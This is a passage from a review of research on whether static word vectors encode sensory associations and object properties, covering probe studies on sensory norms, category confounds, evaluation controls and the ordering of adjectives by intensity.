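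The three strongest patterns accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in the table. None of the other 78 accounted for as much as 3 per cent, so Louwerse and Connell kept three. Scores on the first correlated with people's ratings for sight (0.52) and touch (0.26), scores on the second with taste (0.49) and smell (0.46), and scores on the third with hearing (0.57). They then assigned each adjective to the pattern on which it scored highest, and checked this against the sense that people had rated strongest:

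| Group | Adjectives in the group that the method found | Other adjectives that it wrongly included | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight and touch | 67% | 17% | 1.45 |
| Hearing | 84% | 10% | 2.29 |
| Taste and smell | 74% | 17% | 1.58 |

The last column combines the other two to measure how well the method separates members of a group from non-members, with 0 for guessing. Hearing words stood out most clearly. The ratings were used only to name the patterns, not to find them, so overfitting is less of a worry here than with a probe that learns 300 weights from human labels. But every word on the list described something people can sense, so the results don't show whether the method can separate sensory words like *blaring* from abstract ones like *republic*.

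Louwerse and Connell concluded that word statistics cannot separate sight from touch, or taste from smell, but that may be too strong. They chose to keep three patterns, so their analysis could not separate all five senses. The same pairs also overlap in people's ratings, where the only positive correlations between senses were 0.38 for sight with touch and 0.78 for taste with smell. As Louwerse and Connell point out, anything people can touch they can also see, and anything with a taste has a smell. The merged groups may therefore reflect how people experience things as much as what the word counts leave out.

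Louwerse and Connell also asked whether people rely on the same three groups. In an earlier experiment by Connell and Dermot Lynott, 24 people judged statements such as "moth can be speckled", each following a statement about the same sense or a different one. Among the fastest third of responses, switching between the three groups slowed people by about 11 milliseconds, while switching between the five senses had no reliable effect. Among the slowest third, switching between the five senses slowed people by about 39 milliseconds, and the three groups no longer mattered. They took this to mean that people first use rough associations between words and only later imagine the experience in detail. The statistical support is weak. The test statistics for the two key differences are F = 3.08 and F = 3.54, which correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.08 and 0.06, although the paper gives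 0.03 for both.

### Predicting Binder's ratings

Two later studies, Utsumi's *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) and Chersoni, Santus and colleagues' *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (2021), used actual word vectors and Binder's 65 attributes of experience, which divide the senses more finely. In both, the researchers trained a probe on all of Binder's words except one, predicted the 65 ratings of the left-out word, and repeated this for every word. For each attribute, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual ratings.

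Utsumi built skip-gram vectors, GloVe vectors and a compressed table of positive PMI separately from Wikipedia and the Corpus of Contemporary American English. With the American corpus and a small neural network as the probe, the average correlation was 0.63 for skip-gram, 0.55 for GloVe and 0.44 for the PMI table. Wikipedia gave worse predictions for skip-gram (0.58) and GloVe (0.52), although it was more than three times as large.

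Utsumi's probes most accurately predicted ratings for attributes to do with causes, thinking, social life and attention, with correlations above 0.7 for the best vectors. Among Binder's fourteen groups of attributes, touch and bodily feeling ranked fifth for accuracy, sight seventh, hearing tenth, smell eleventh and taste last. The probes predicted some sensory attributes much more accurately than their groups as a whole, and predicted Vision, Pattern, Shape and Texture about as accurately as abstract attributes.

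Chersoni and colleagues got higher correlations with vectors they trained on 3.9 billion words of web pages and Wikipedia. The average was 0.74 for skip-gram, 0.69 for GloVe and 0.75 for fastText, compared with −0.01 for random vectors. The best static vectors came from a version of skip-gram that counted grammatically linked words as neighbours, such as a verb and its object, instead of words within two places of each other. These vectors averaged 0.77, the same as BERT.

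Averages for the fourteen groups ran from roughly 0.65 to 0.9, and individual sensory and bodily attributes from about 0.4 to 0.9. Social and mental attributes again did best, and most of the sensory groups did worse. Within sight, the probes were most accurate for colour, shape and movement. They predicted how fast a thing moves much better than how slow, but there was no such gap between brightness and darkness. Within hearing, Chersoni and colleagues singled out Loud, Music and Speech as very well predicted. Although loudness is a property, the result for Loud is not clear evidence for the second, stronger claim, because most of Binder's words are nouns and a probe can do well on Loud by recognising the kinds of thing that make noise.

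A retrieval test better shows how detailed the predictions are. For each word, Chersoni and colleagues ranked all 534 words by how closely their real ratings matched the 65 predicted ones. With skip-gram vectors, the right word came first 19 per cent of the time and in the top ten 64 per cent of the time. With GloVe, the figures were 18 and 58 per cent. With random vectors, the right word was in the top ten only about 1 per cent of the time. The predictions are therefore much more specific than "this is a sound", but usually not specific enough to identify the word.

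Chersoni and colleagues also tested verbs. VerbNet, a database that sorts English verbs into classes, has one class for verbs of making a sound and another for animal sounds. Probes distinguished verbs in the first class from other verbs with 70 per cent accuracy using skip-gram or fastText vectors and 65 per cent using GloVe vectors, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. For animal sounds, accuracy was 87 per cent with skip-gram, 93 with fastText and 83 with GloVe, compared with a baseline of 56. The test sets were small, some with little more than twenty verbs, so one verb could change a score by several points.

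To see what these probes used, the researchers converted the fastText vectors into predicted Binder ratings and retrained the probes on those ratings. For verbs of making a sound, the five attributes with the most weight were Audition, Loud, Sound, High and Music. For verbs of cooking, the top three were Taste, Temperature and Smell. The vectors therefore encoded the link to the right sense, even where it was too weak to sort every verb correctly.

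Taste was the worst of Utsumi's fourteen groups but among the best in the later study by Chersoni and colleagues, although both used Binder's single Taste scale, nearly the same words and the same kind of correlation. The studies differed in training text, probes and window size, which was ten words in Utsumi's study and two in the other. Taste ratings are also hard to rank because most words have almost nothing to do with taste.

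### Whether taste and smell are the best captured

The same problem affects the largest test of sense association, the probes that Gupta and colleagues built from 34,110 entries in the Lancaster norms and named SENSE. Besides the small neural network, they tried a method with no weights to learn. It finds the five training words whose vectors are most similar to the new word's and averages their ratings, giving closer words more influence. With ratings rescaled to 0 to 1, guessing the average gave an error of 0.028. The two methods gave these errors:

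| Vectors | Five nearest words | Neural network | Share of the guessing error removed by the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.015 | 0.016 | about 46% |
| GloVe | 0.018 | 0.017 | about 39% |
| BERT | 0.020 | 0.016 | about 43% |

In the best result, the typical error fell from about 0.84 points to about 0.61 on the original scale of 0 to 5. Predicting from a word's five nearest neighbours worked as well as using a neural network. A word's nearest neighbours in Word2Vec tend to be words that people experience in similar ways, which is enough to predict the senses it is associated with.

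The probes beat guessing on all eleven scales. The error was lowest for taste and smell and highest for sight and hearing, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that word patterns capture taste and smell well. But squared error depends on how much the ratings vary. If nearly every word scores close to zero for smell, always predicting a score near zero will produce only small errors.

Ratings of Mandarin words show how large this effect can be. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026), 291 native speakers rated words on the same eleven scales as the Lancaster norms. The last column below gives the square of the standard deviation, on the same scale as Gupta and colleagues' errors. This is the error of a program that guesses the average for every word.

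| Sense | Average rating (0 to 5) | Standard deviation | Error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 2.71 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| Hearing | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.034 |
| Touch | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.023 |
| Taste | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.021 |
| Inside the body | 2.56 | 0.71 | 0.020 |
| Smell | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.019 |

Sight and hearing have the largest errors here too, and taste and smell have some of the smallest, even though no word vectors are used. R² gives a fairer comparison because it allows for the error of guessing. If a probe had an error of 0.012 for smell and 0.018 for sight, smell would look better captured, but R² would be 0.38 for smell and 0.50 for sight. Gupta and colleagues report squared error for each sense, not R², so their ranking does not show which senses the vectors capture best.

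Chen and colleagues did calculate R² for each sense. They used static vectors trained on Chinese web pages and news, and fitted a linear probe for each scale. The vectors covered 2,859 of their words. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.62 across the eleven scales, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. Chen and colleagues concluded that language encodes sight more fully than taste and smell, the opposite of Gupta and colleagues' ranking. But taste and smell also did comparatively well by R² in the Chinese data.

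More than 80 per cent of the Mandarin words had ratings below 1 for taste and for smell. R² therefore depends heavily on the few words with high ratings, most of which are presumably foods, whereas rank correlation gives the order of low-rated words just as much weight, even though the difference between ratings of 0.2 and 0.3 may mean nothing. People rated the Mandarin word for *breakfast* 4.5 for taste, and the probe predicted 3.0. They rated the word for *longing* 0.55, and the probe predicted 0.48. The predictions clearly separated the two words, although the one for *breakfast* was too low.

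Chen and colleagues attribute the poor ranking partly to the lopsided ratings and partly to their probe, which pulls its predictions towards the average when the vectors contain little relevant information. The ratings seem the more likely cause, because pulling every prediction in by the same proportion would not change their order. On this evidence, a probe can use static vectors to identify words for things with a strong taste or smell, but there is no good evidence that the vectors capture taste and smell better than sight or hearing.

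Links between words and senses also carry over from one language to another. Chersoni, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Learning of Modality Exclusivity Norms with Crosslingual Word Embeddings*, trained a probe on English ratings, using vectors that place words from several languages in a shared space. Its predictions for a language it had not been trained on correlated moderately to highly with people's ratings.

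### Invented words

Gupta and colleagues also tested SENSE on made-up words. Word2Vec and GloVe have no vectors for such words, so this part of the study used BERT, which can process any string of letters. From a large set of pronounceable nonsense words, the researchers picked the twelve with the highest predicted rating on each scale. *Crilollering*, for instance, got the maximum for hearing. They then asked 281 students questions such as which three of seven nonsense words relate most to hearing. In each question, SENSE had rated three of the seven words highly for that sense, so each random pick had a 43 per cent chance of being right.

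On six of the eleven scales, a word's SENSE rating correlated with how often students chose it. The correlation was 0.73 for sensations inside the body, 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste. Touch and smell were among the five scales with no significant correlation.

The lack of a significant result for touch is weaker evidence than it looks, because each scale had only 28 words, and with so few, a true correlation of 0.3 would usually fail to reach significance. On real words, SENSE did better than chance for touch. Invented words have no history of use, so BERT can draw only on their spelling and perhaps their resemblance to real words. The experiment therefore tests whether a word's appearance suggests a sense, and has little bearing on Word2Vec or GloVe.

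### Sharp knives and sharp sounds

Adjectives that apply to more than one sense pose a different problem for static vectors. A knife, a pain or a sound can be sharp, and people speak of warm colours, bright notes, rough voices and sweet melodies. Lynott and colleagues mention that researchers have used sensory ratings to study metaphors such as *rough sound* and *smooth melody*.

According to Speed and Majid (2017), English speakers who rate words for each of the five senses give high ratings on more than one. We can't infer from this alone how common uses like *sharp sound* are. A word such as *prickly* can score high for both touch and sight without changing meaning, because people feel and see the same thorns. *Sharp* is harder to represent in a word vector because its uses concern different things.

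How a vector mixes these uses follows from the definition of PMI. Let $\pi_s$ be the share of a word's appearances in which it has sense $s$. The ratio inside the logarithm is then a weighted average over the senses:

$$\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\sum_s \pi_s\,\frac{P(c\mid w,s)}{P(c)}$$

Word2Vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, which all its senses share. Suppose that 70 per cent of the uses of *sharp* in a corpus concern edges, 20 per cent pains and 10 per cent sounds. Suppose also that *blade* is 20 times as common as chance near the edge sense, *whistle* is 20 times as common as chance near the sound sense, and both occur at the chance rate near the other senses. Across all uses of *sharp*, *blade* is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 = 14.3 times as common as chance, which gives a PMI (the base-2 logarithm of this ratio) of 3.8. *Whistle* is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 = 2.9 times as common as chance,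 a PMI of 1.5. If each sense had its own vector, *blade* with the edge sense and *whistle* with the sound sense would each have a PMI of 4.3. The sound sense leaves a much fainter trace in the shared vector than the edge sense, and compression may weaken it further.

People seem to handle a word with several meanings differently. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* gives ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, and compares them with the Lancaster ratings of the same words on their own. The Lancaster ratings were slightly closer to the ratings for a word's more dominant meaning. For *market*, they were close to the ratings for a fish market or a flea market. Ratings for the stock market or the housing market were lower on almost every scale, especially sight.

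A probe therefore learns to match a vector that mixes all of a word's uses in a corpus to a rating that mostly reflects one of them. The mismatch is probably worst when writers favour a different meaning from the one people think of first. In vectors trained on news, for example, the vector for *market* may largely reflect stock markets, while somebody who sees the word alone thinks of stalls. The examples in these norms are mostly nouns, so they give only indirect evidence about *sharp* or *bright*.

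Louwerse and Connell's corpus counts give a more direct hint of how having several uses affects an adjective's classification. Their method grouped *sweet*, which people rate as mainly a taste word, and *fresh*, which people link to smell, with the words for sight and touch. It correctly put narrower words, such as *jammy*, *orangey* and *chocolatey*, in the group for taste and smell. One would expect this if *sweet* also appears in descriptions of faces and people, but the counts do not record what each *sweet* describes, so we cannot tell from them how often that happens. Some errors must have other causes. The method put *beery* and *scentless* among the words for hearing, more likely because they are rare than because people use them to describe sounds.

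The results for Binder's words partly fit this pattern. Of the 47 kinds of word Utsumi compared, words for visual properties, touch properties and properties that involve several senses were among the five hardest to predict. Words for properties of sound were among the easiest. Utsumi suggests, more simply, that verbs and adjectives are harder to learn because the vocabulary contains fewer of them. Binder's set has only 39 adjectives, too few to separate that explanation from the effect of mixed uses.

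## Which sensory properties an object has

Sandpaper and velvet are both strongly associated with touch, but only sandpaper is rough. To test whether word vectors encode properties such as roughness, researchers usually train one probe for each property in the feature norms. Many of these probes do well, but they may detect only the kind of thing that tends to have the property, rather than the property itself.

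### Categories and attributes

In *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015) trained probes on four kinds of word vector to predict the properties of concrete nouns. They divided these into taxonomic properties, which give a thing's category, such as *is a bird*, and attributive properties, which are all the others, including colour and size. The average F1 reached 0.73 for taxonomic properties but never rose above 0.37 for attributive ones.

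Collell and Moens (2016), in *Is an Image Worth More than a Thousand Words?*, divided the attributes more finely. They kept 43 attributes from the McRae norms, each of which applied to at least 25 of their 400 things. For each attribute, they trained a linear probe on GloVe vectors built from 840 billion words of web text. They trained on four fifths of the words and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every word had been tested. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on features that an image-recognition network extracted from up to 500 photographs of each thing.

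GloVe again did better on categories than on most other attributes. It beat the photographs on what things are for and on general facts about them, and generally did worse on shape, colour and movement. But GloVe did better on *has a handle*, although handles are visible, and the photographs did better on *is a bird*. Collell and Moens explain these exceptions by how alike the objects look. Birds resemble one another, but a doorknob looks nothing like a bag's handle, and only their shared use connects them.

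Touch and sound were hard to predict from either image or word vectors. Collell and Moens suggest that things with such attributes have little in common, either in how they look or in the words that surround their names. Soft things, for instance, were scattered throughout both vector spaces. But the touch result rests on one attribute with 26 examples and the sound result on one with 34, compared with 14 attributes for shape and surface. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the vectors lack the information, because the classifier may be at fault. Collell and Moens did get similar results with several other classifiers, including ensembles of decision trees.

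### One probe for each of 775 features

Lucy and Gauthier ran a much larger test. In their first experiments, on the McRae norms, sensory features seemed to score worse than categories and functions. They predicted the same gap in the CSLB norms and tested for it using 597 things and the 775 features that applied to at least five of them. Making the prediction first makes the result more credible, because 775 features can be grouped in many ways and some grouping will show a gap by chance.

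To limit overfitting, Lucy and Gauthier used *L2 regularisation*, which penalises large weights, and chose the strength of the penalty separately for each feature. They left out one word at a time and checked how well a probe trained on the others predicted whether that word had the feature. In this check, they gave the words with the feature the same total weight as the words without it, so for a feature with five examples, each example counted about 118 times as much as each of the other 592 words.

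They then compared the median F1 of the taxonomic and functional features with the median F1 of the sensory ones. They left out "encyclopaedic" features, a mixture of facts and simple descriptions such as *is fresh*. These are the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the gap, in F1 points out of 100:

| Vectors | Gap in favour of taxonomic and functional features |
|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 7.67 to 24.0 |
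| Word2Vec, Google News | 7.13 to 20.6 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and Gigaword | −1.25 to 15.7 |

Sensory features did worse with two of the three sets of vectors. For the third set, the interval includes zero, and functional features scored far lower than sensory ones. The result also depends on how features are grouped. The McRae team treated features to do with swimming, flying and eating as sensory, while the CSLB team moved many of them to the functional group. Flying is visible, so some readers may prefer the older McRae grouping, which would probably give a different gap.

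Scores varied widely within every group:

| Group | F1 below 50 | F1 above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Senses other than sight | is chewy, is solid, is high pitched | is hard, smells good, is juicy |
| Sight | is triangular, is curved, has a string | has whiskers, has a shell, has a clasp |
| Category | is an ingredient, is a home, is a vessel | is a tool, is seafood, is a boat |

Many of the high-scoring visual features name a part, such as *has legs* or *has an engine*, and most things with whiskers are mammals. The low-scoring features and categories both seem to apply to very different things. Triangular things may be musical instruments, road signs or slices of cake, and many kinds of things can serve as ingredients or homes.

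Word2Vec and GloVe also failed on much the same features. Their scores across the 775 features had a correlation of 0.83, although the vectors came from different algorithms and different text. Lucy and Gauthier offer two explanations but could not distinguish between them. Co-occurrence may be a poor source of information about these features, or the norms may omit so many correct answers for these features that no vectors could score well.

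The F1 scores also need caution, because Lucy and Gauthier used held-out words to set the penalty but do not say whether the scores came from held-out words. Scores can be much lower on new words than on training words. *Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) gave each feature its own vector in the same space as the GloVe vectors, then ranked features by how close they were to each word. It recovered about 90 per cent of the features that people had listed for training words, but for new words it recovered 35 per cent in the McRae norms and 44 per cent in the CSLB norms.

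### Birds and feathers

The score that a probe can get merely by recognising a category is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share $p$ of the things in some category have a property, and that a share $r$ of all the things with the property belong to that category. A probe that detects only the category then has

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

If a list includes 40 birds, and they are the only things on it with feathers, $p$ and $r$ are both 1 and a probe for birds gets a perfect score on *has feathers*. If 10 of the birds and 10 other things on the list are yellow, $p$ is 0.25, $r$ is 0.5, and the same probe scores 0.33 on *is yellow*. The difference between the scores comes entirely from how the properties are spread across categories. Neither score is evidence that the vectors contain anything about feathers or colour beyond what follows from being a bird.

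The predictions that Derby and colleagues print fit this account. The ten features closest to *kingfisher*, a word the program had not trained on, were that it has wings, flies, has a beak, has feathers, is a bird, eats, has a tail, swims, has legs and lays eggs. Nearly all of these are true of almost any bird, and none mentions its blue and orange plumage. The top ten for *avocado* included both green and red, and the top ten for *dragon* both big and small. Researchers who study people born blind also disagree about how much language reveals about the looks of particular animals.

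Gajbhiye, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022), in *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders*, measured how well similarity alone can predict properties. They used an extended version of the McRae norms, which has yes-or-no labels for 50 properties of 514 things. In the usual test, the program trains on labels for every property but only some of the things. To decide whether peaches are eaten in summer, their simplest method finds the thing in the training set whose vector is most similar to that of *peach* and copies its label. Apples, bananas, oranges and pears are all labelled as eaten in summer in the training set, so the method can answer without any information linking peaches to summer.

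With Word2Vec vectors this method scored an F1 of 70.8 out of 100, and with GloVe vectors 68.8. Always answering "yes" scored 30.3. Estimated human performance on the same test was 67, which suggests that the labels are somewhat arbitrary. Gajbhiye and colleagues then held out properties instead of things, so the program had no labels for a property such as *eaten in summer* and had to copy from the most similar property. The scores fell to 25.0 and 20.3, no better than the 26.5 from random guessing.

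That second test is much harder than an ordinary probe. A program given no examples of red things may fail because it can't find the relevant pattern, even if the vectors contain one. The drop therefore doesn't show that Word2Vec and GloVe lack information about properties. The experiment does show that a program can score well on the usual test by copying from a similar thing, so a high score isn't evidence that the vectors contain this information.

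### Test sets with close negatives

*Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) tries to separate properties from categories by comparing two methods on Word2Vec vectors. The first averages the vectors of words for things known to have a property, then assigns that property to the words nearest the average. The second is a trained classifier, which can give weight to some patterns in the vectors and ignore the rest. Both methods should work if a property follows from overall similarity, but only the classifier should work if the property appears in the contexts of otherwise unlike things.

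The study used the CSLB features that applied to at least 20 things, and tested each word with a classifier trained on all the others. It also measured how alike the things sharing a property were by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs, which gave 0.50 for juicy things and 0.15 for heavy things. Scores tended to be higher for properties whose things were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for the nearest-words method, 0.52 for a logistic classifier and 0.59 for a small neural network.

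For *is juicy*, the nearest-words method scored 0.71, against 0.48 and 0.56 for the two classifiers. The high score for juiciness in Lucy and Gauthier's test therefore probably reflects the similarity among fruit words. *Is hard* also scored high in their test, but scored below 0.3 here with every method. The two studies used different vectors in these comparisons, so the drop may not come only from testing on held-out words.

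The CSLB norms list *is a bird* as a feature of *falcon*, but not *is an animal*. To avoid treating such missing features as false, Sommerauer and Fokkens built a cleaner dataset for a few properties, with verified negative examples. They inferred some negatives logically, since food has no wheels. For others, they looked for words close to the positive examples and asked crowd workers whether the property applied. They used *sledge* and *ship*, for example, to find vehicles without wheels.

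The table below gives their F1 scores on this dataset. The "always yes" column, calculated from the number of examples, gives the F1 score of a program that says everything has the property.

| Property | Words with it / without it | Always "yes" | Nearest words | Logistic classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Is red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
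| Is black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted that vectors would capture properties that affect what people do with a thing, such as danger, but not colours, which seldom matter to how a thing behaves. They take the results as tentative support. The contrast is real but smaller than the raw scores suggest. The neural network scores 0.88 on *is dangerous* and 0.54 on *is red*, but always answering "yes" would score 0.77 and 0.42. The network closes about half the gap between this baseline and a perfect score for danger, two fifths for yellow and one fifth for red.

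The classifiers did well at identifying black things and wooden things, although both properties were expected to be difficult. Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute this to the dataset. Many of the black things were animals, and a large part of the things not made of wood were animals or food. A classifier that distinguished animals from other things would have scored well on both properties without any information about colour or material.

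They also made smaller sets that contained only crowd-judged words, which are better balanced across categories. The classifiers lost at most a few points on these sets, scoring between 0.80 and 0.96 on danger, killing and living in the sea, the three properties with enough judgements. None of the three is a sensory property, so the best-controlled results provide little evidence about whether the vectors encode how things look, sound or feel.

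The individual answers are more encouraging about properties in general. The classifiers labelled *rhinoceros* as dangerous but not *giraffe* or *zebra*. The neural network rejected *imitation pistol*, although its vector is close to those of real weapons, and all the classifiers accepted *cocaine*, whose vector is far from them. They also distinguished *unicycle* and *ambulance*, which have wheels, from *sled*, which does not. A probe that had learned only "weapon" or "vehicle" would get these wrong. Wheels are visible, but they also affect how a thing moves and which verbs go with it, so success with wheels does not imply success with colour.

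Words with several meanings were also a problem. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on words that name only an animal or only a food, then tested them on words such as *chicken* and *rabbit*. The classifiers recognised animals well (F1 of 0.88) but food badly (0.36), because they identified each word only by its more common use. A classifier that predicts feature norms from vectors may therefore find *has fur* for *rabbit* but miss *is tasty*.

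### Controls for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control for probes of language models that applies equally to static vectors. They trained the same probe on random labels and called the difference between its scores on the real and random labels *selectivity*. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones is memorising its examples. This control catches overfitting, but it cannot catch a probe that has learned a category instead of a property. Random labels don't follow categories, so a probe that detects birds rather than feathers will still have high selectivity.

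Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, uses controls that address categories directly. His main example is geography. From the averaged static vectors of the words in a place's name, linear probes predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, on 39,585 places. To find out how much of such a result is just knowledge of the country, Barenholtz compares each probe with an "oracle", a program that is given the correct country and always predicts the average position of the places in it. He also subtracts each country's average from both the true and the predicted values, and correlates what is left:

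$$r_{\text{within}}=\mathrm{corr}\left(y_i-\bar y_{g(i)},\;\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y}_{g(i)}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for item $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, $g(i)$ is the item's group, and bars mark averages over that group. A probe that has learned only which group each item belongs to scores zero. By this measure, both static vectors and language models ordered places within a country poorly. Barenholtz also holds out whole continents, so that a probe cannot rely on other places from the same part of the world.

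These controls would suit sensory properties well. If a probe for loudness ratings has learned only that vehicles are loud and fruits are silent, its predictions will correlate highly with the ratings overall but not among vehicles. Holding out all the vehicles would show whether what it learned from loud animals and loud tools also applies to vehicles. Chersoni and colleagues, whose probes did well on Binder's Loud scale, left out one word at a time, so the other words of the same kind stayed in the training set.

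Barenholtz also tested pain, using 200 short first-person sentences from an earlier study. Half were about physical, social or other pain, and half were controls about fear, other bad feelings, painless sensations or nothing in particular. Barenholtz represented each sentence by the average of its static word vectors, which discards word order. When the sentences were ranked along a simple direction in this space, a pain sentence still came above a control sentence about 85 to 88 per cent of the time. Word choice alone therefore distinguishes the pain sentences fairly reliably. Barenholtz cautions against reading too much into the same result in language models, because it does not require any representation of pain beyond these word associations.

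### Gaps in the lists

All these controls make the vectors look worse, but gaps in the norms can cause probes to underestimate what the vectors encode. Oneata, Elliott and Frank point out that the McRae norms list teeth for tigers but not for cats, so a probe that correctly predicts that cats have teeth is marked wrong. Derby and colleagues found that many of the features their method predicted but people had not listed were reasonable.

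Having few examples also makes the scores unstable. If five objects have a feature and a probe finds four of them with no false positives, its F1 is 0.89, but if it finds only three, its F1 is 0.75. One word can therefore change a score by more than the low end of the gap Lucy and Gauthier found between sensory and other features, though medians over many features partly reduce this noise.

Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, tried to fix both problems. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether each of 278 McRae attributes is a common trait of each of 1,854 things from a newer collection. This took more than 515,000 questions and cost $127.64. On ten attributes that they checked, GPT-4o agreed with 94 to 100 per cent of the features that people had listed. The number of things labelled as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, as laying eggs from 39 to 83, and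 as dangerous from 121 to 299.

Part of that growth comes from the longer list of things, which is about 3.4 times the length of the McRae list. The numbers of egg-layers and dangerous things grew by less than that, so only the figure for taste is clear evidence that people had left a great deal out. The check on ten attributes tested whether GPT-4o missed features, but not whether it added false ones. GPT-4o learned largely from text, so its mistakes might follow the same associations as word vectors, which would make the vectors look more accurate than they are.

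With these labels, Oneata and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute and tested it on held-out things. They report selectivity, which is the F1 score minus the score a probe would get from the frequency of each label alone. GloVe scored 39.1 and fastText 40.2, compared with 49.8 for Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, so fuller labels did not close the gap between static vectors and newer models. An image network with random weights scored 15.4, so a score modestly above chance does not show that a model has learned anything.

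They also did not remove the effect of categories. Attributes of category, movement and taste were the easiest to predict. The only two taste attributes were *tastes good* and *tastes sweet*, and everything with either is a food, a category every model could recognise. Many of the movement attributes belonged only to animals. For each attribute, Oneata and colleagues calculated what share of the things that had it fell into a single broad category. This share had a correlation of 0.56 with GloVe's scores and 0.58 with fastText's, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in scores between attributes. The rest could come from real information about properties, from narrower categories such as *citrus fruit*, or from noise.

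Oneata and colleagues also predicted Binder's ratings for 155 objects, and their largest errors were on the hearing scales, including Loud. This does not necessarily contradict the good results of Chersoni and colleagues, because errors are larger on scales where the ratings vary more, and Oneata and colleagues fitted 300 weights to about 124 training words without regularisation.

Better norms may narrow the difference between sensory properties and others. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger's *COMPS* (2022) used norms with fewer omissions to test 22 language models on pairs of sentences that attribute the same property to different things. The best accuracy was 71 per cent for taxonomic properties, 57 for functions, 50 for visual properties, 48 for encyclopaedic facts and 43 for the other senses. Misra and colleagues suggest that earlier work may have underestimated what both language models and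 word vectors encode, but they did not test static vectors.

Some researchers attribute the remaining failures to what people write. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019), Forbes, Holtzman and Choi collected more than 200,000 judgements about objects, their properties and what people can do with them. They concluded that models trained on text still learn only associations that somebody has explicitly written down. The copying experiment suggests that this is a little too strong, since a program can infer that peaches are eaten in summer from their resemblance to apples. But this works only for properties that peaches share with similar objects. The vectors encode distinctive properties, such as a peach's fuzzy skin, only if somebody has mentioned them, and people often leave out what everyone already knows.

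## Ordering things between opposite adjectives

Opposites such as *loud* and *quiet* have very similar word vectors because they fit the same sentences. This makes it hard to build a scale for testing ordering claims, such as that thunder is louder than rain, by measuring how close each noun is to the two adjectives.

### How close opposites lie

*Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that the words most similar to *small* in GloVe include its antonyms *large* and *big*, its synonyms *tiny* and *little*, and other words such as *very* and *some*. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) warns that *hot* and *cold* can have as high a cosine similarity as true synonyms, and that the problem persists in newer language models. The cosine between a noun and *loud* therefore mostly measures how much the noun has to do with sound, not how loud it is.

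The vectors contain information that separates opposites from synonyms. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) describes a program that learned to distinguish them using ordinary word vectors and a small labelled sample. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes a method that pushes the vectors of known antonyms apart, which makes cosine similarity match human judgements better. But the list of antonyms comes from outside the training text, so vectors altered this way can't show what co-occurrence alone encodes.

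### Warm, hot, scalding

Many adjectives, such as *warm*, *hot* and *scalding*, mark degrees on a scale. Kim and de Marneffe found in 2013 that the point halfway between the Word2Vec vectors of two opposites, such as *furious* and *happy*, lies close to a word of intermediate degree, in this case *unhappy*. They tested only a small set of word pairs, but the result suggests that the space between two opposites is partly ordered by degree.

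Garí Soler and Apidianaki treated intensity as a direction in vector space in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous* (2020). *Gorgeous* and *pretty* both describe beauty, so subtracting the vector for *pretty* from the vector for *gorgeous* should leave mainly the difference in strength. They averaged such differences over many scales and ranked other adjectives by their cosine similarity to the average. Their test data included several sensory scales, such as one with *soft*, *quiet*, *inaudible* and *silent*, and another with *damp*, *moist* and *wet*. BERT ranked the adjectives better than Word2Vec did.

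Word frequency may explain part of any success at ordering adjectives by intensity. The mildest adjective was more common than the most extreme one in 75 per cent of the scales, and ranking adjectives by frequency alone put 57 to 74 per cent of pairs in the right order, depending on the dataset. Static vectors do well at the easier task of recognising which adjectives have degrees. In *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (2021), by the same two researchers, a classifier using fastText vectors was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one using BERT.

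### Projecting nouns onto a line

The same subtraction can order nouns, a method called *semantic projection*. It needs a few words for each end of a scale, $p_1,\dots,p_m$ for the high end and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the low end. Subtracting every low word's vector from every high word's vector and averaging the results gives one direction, $a$. A noun's score is how far its vector $w$ extends along that direction:

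$$a=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_i-q_j),\qquad \text{score}(w)=\frac{w\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

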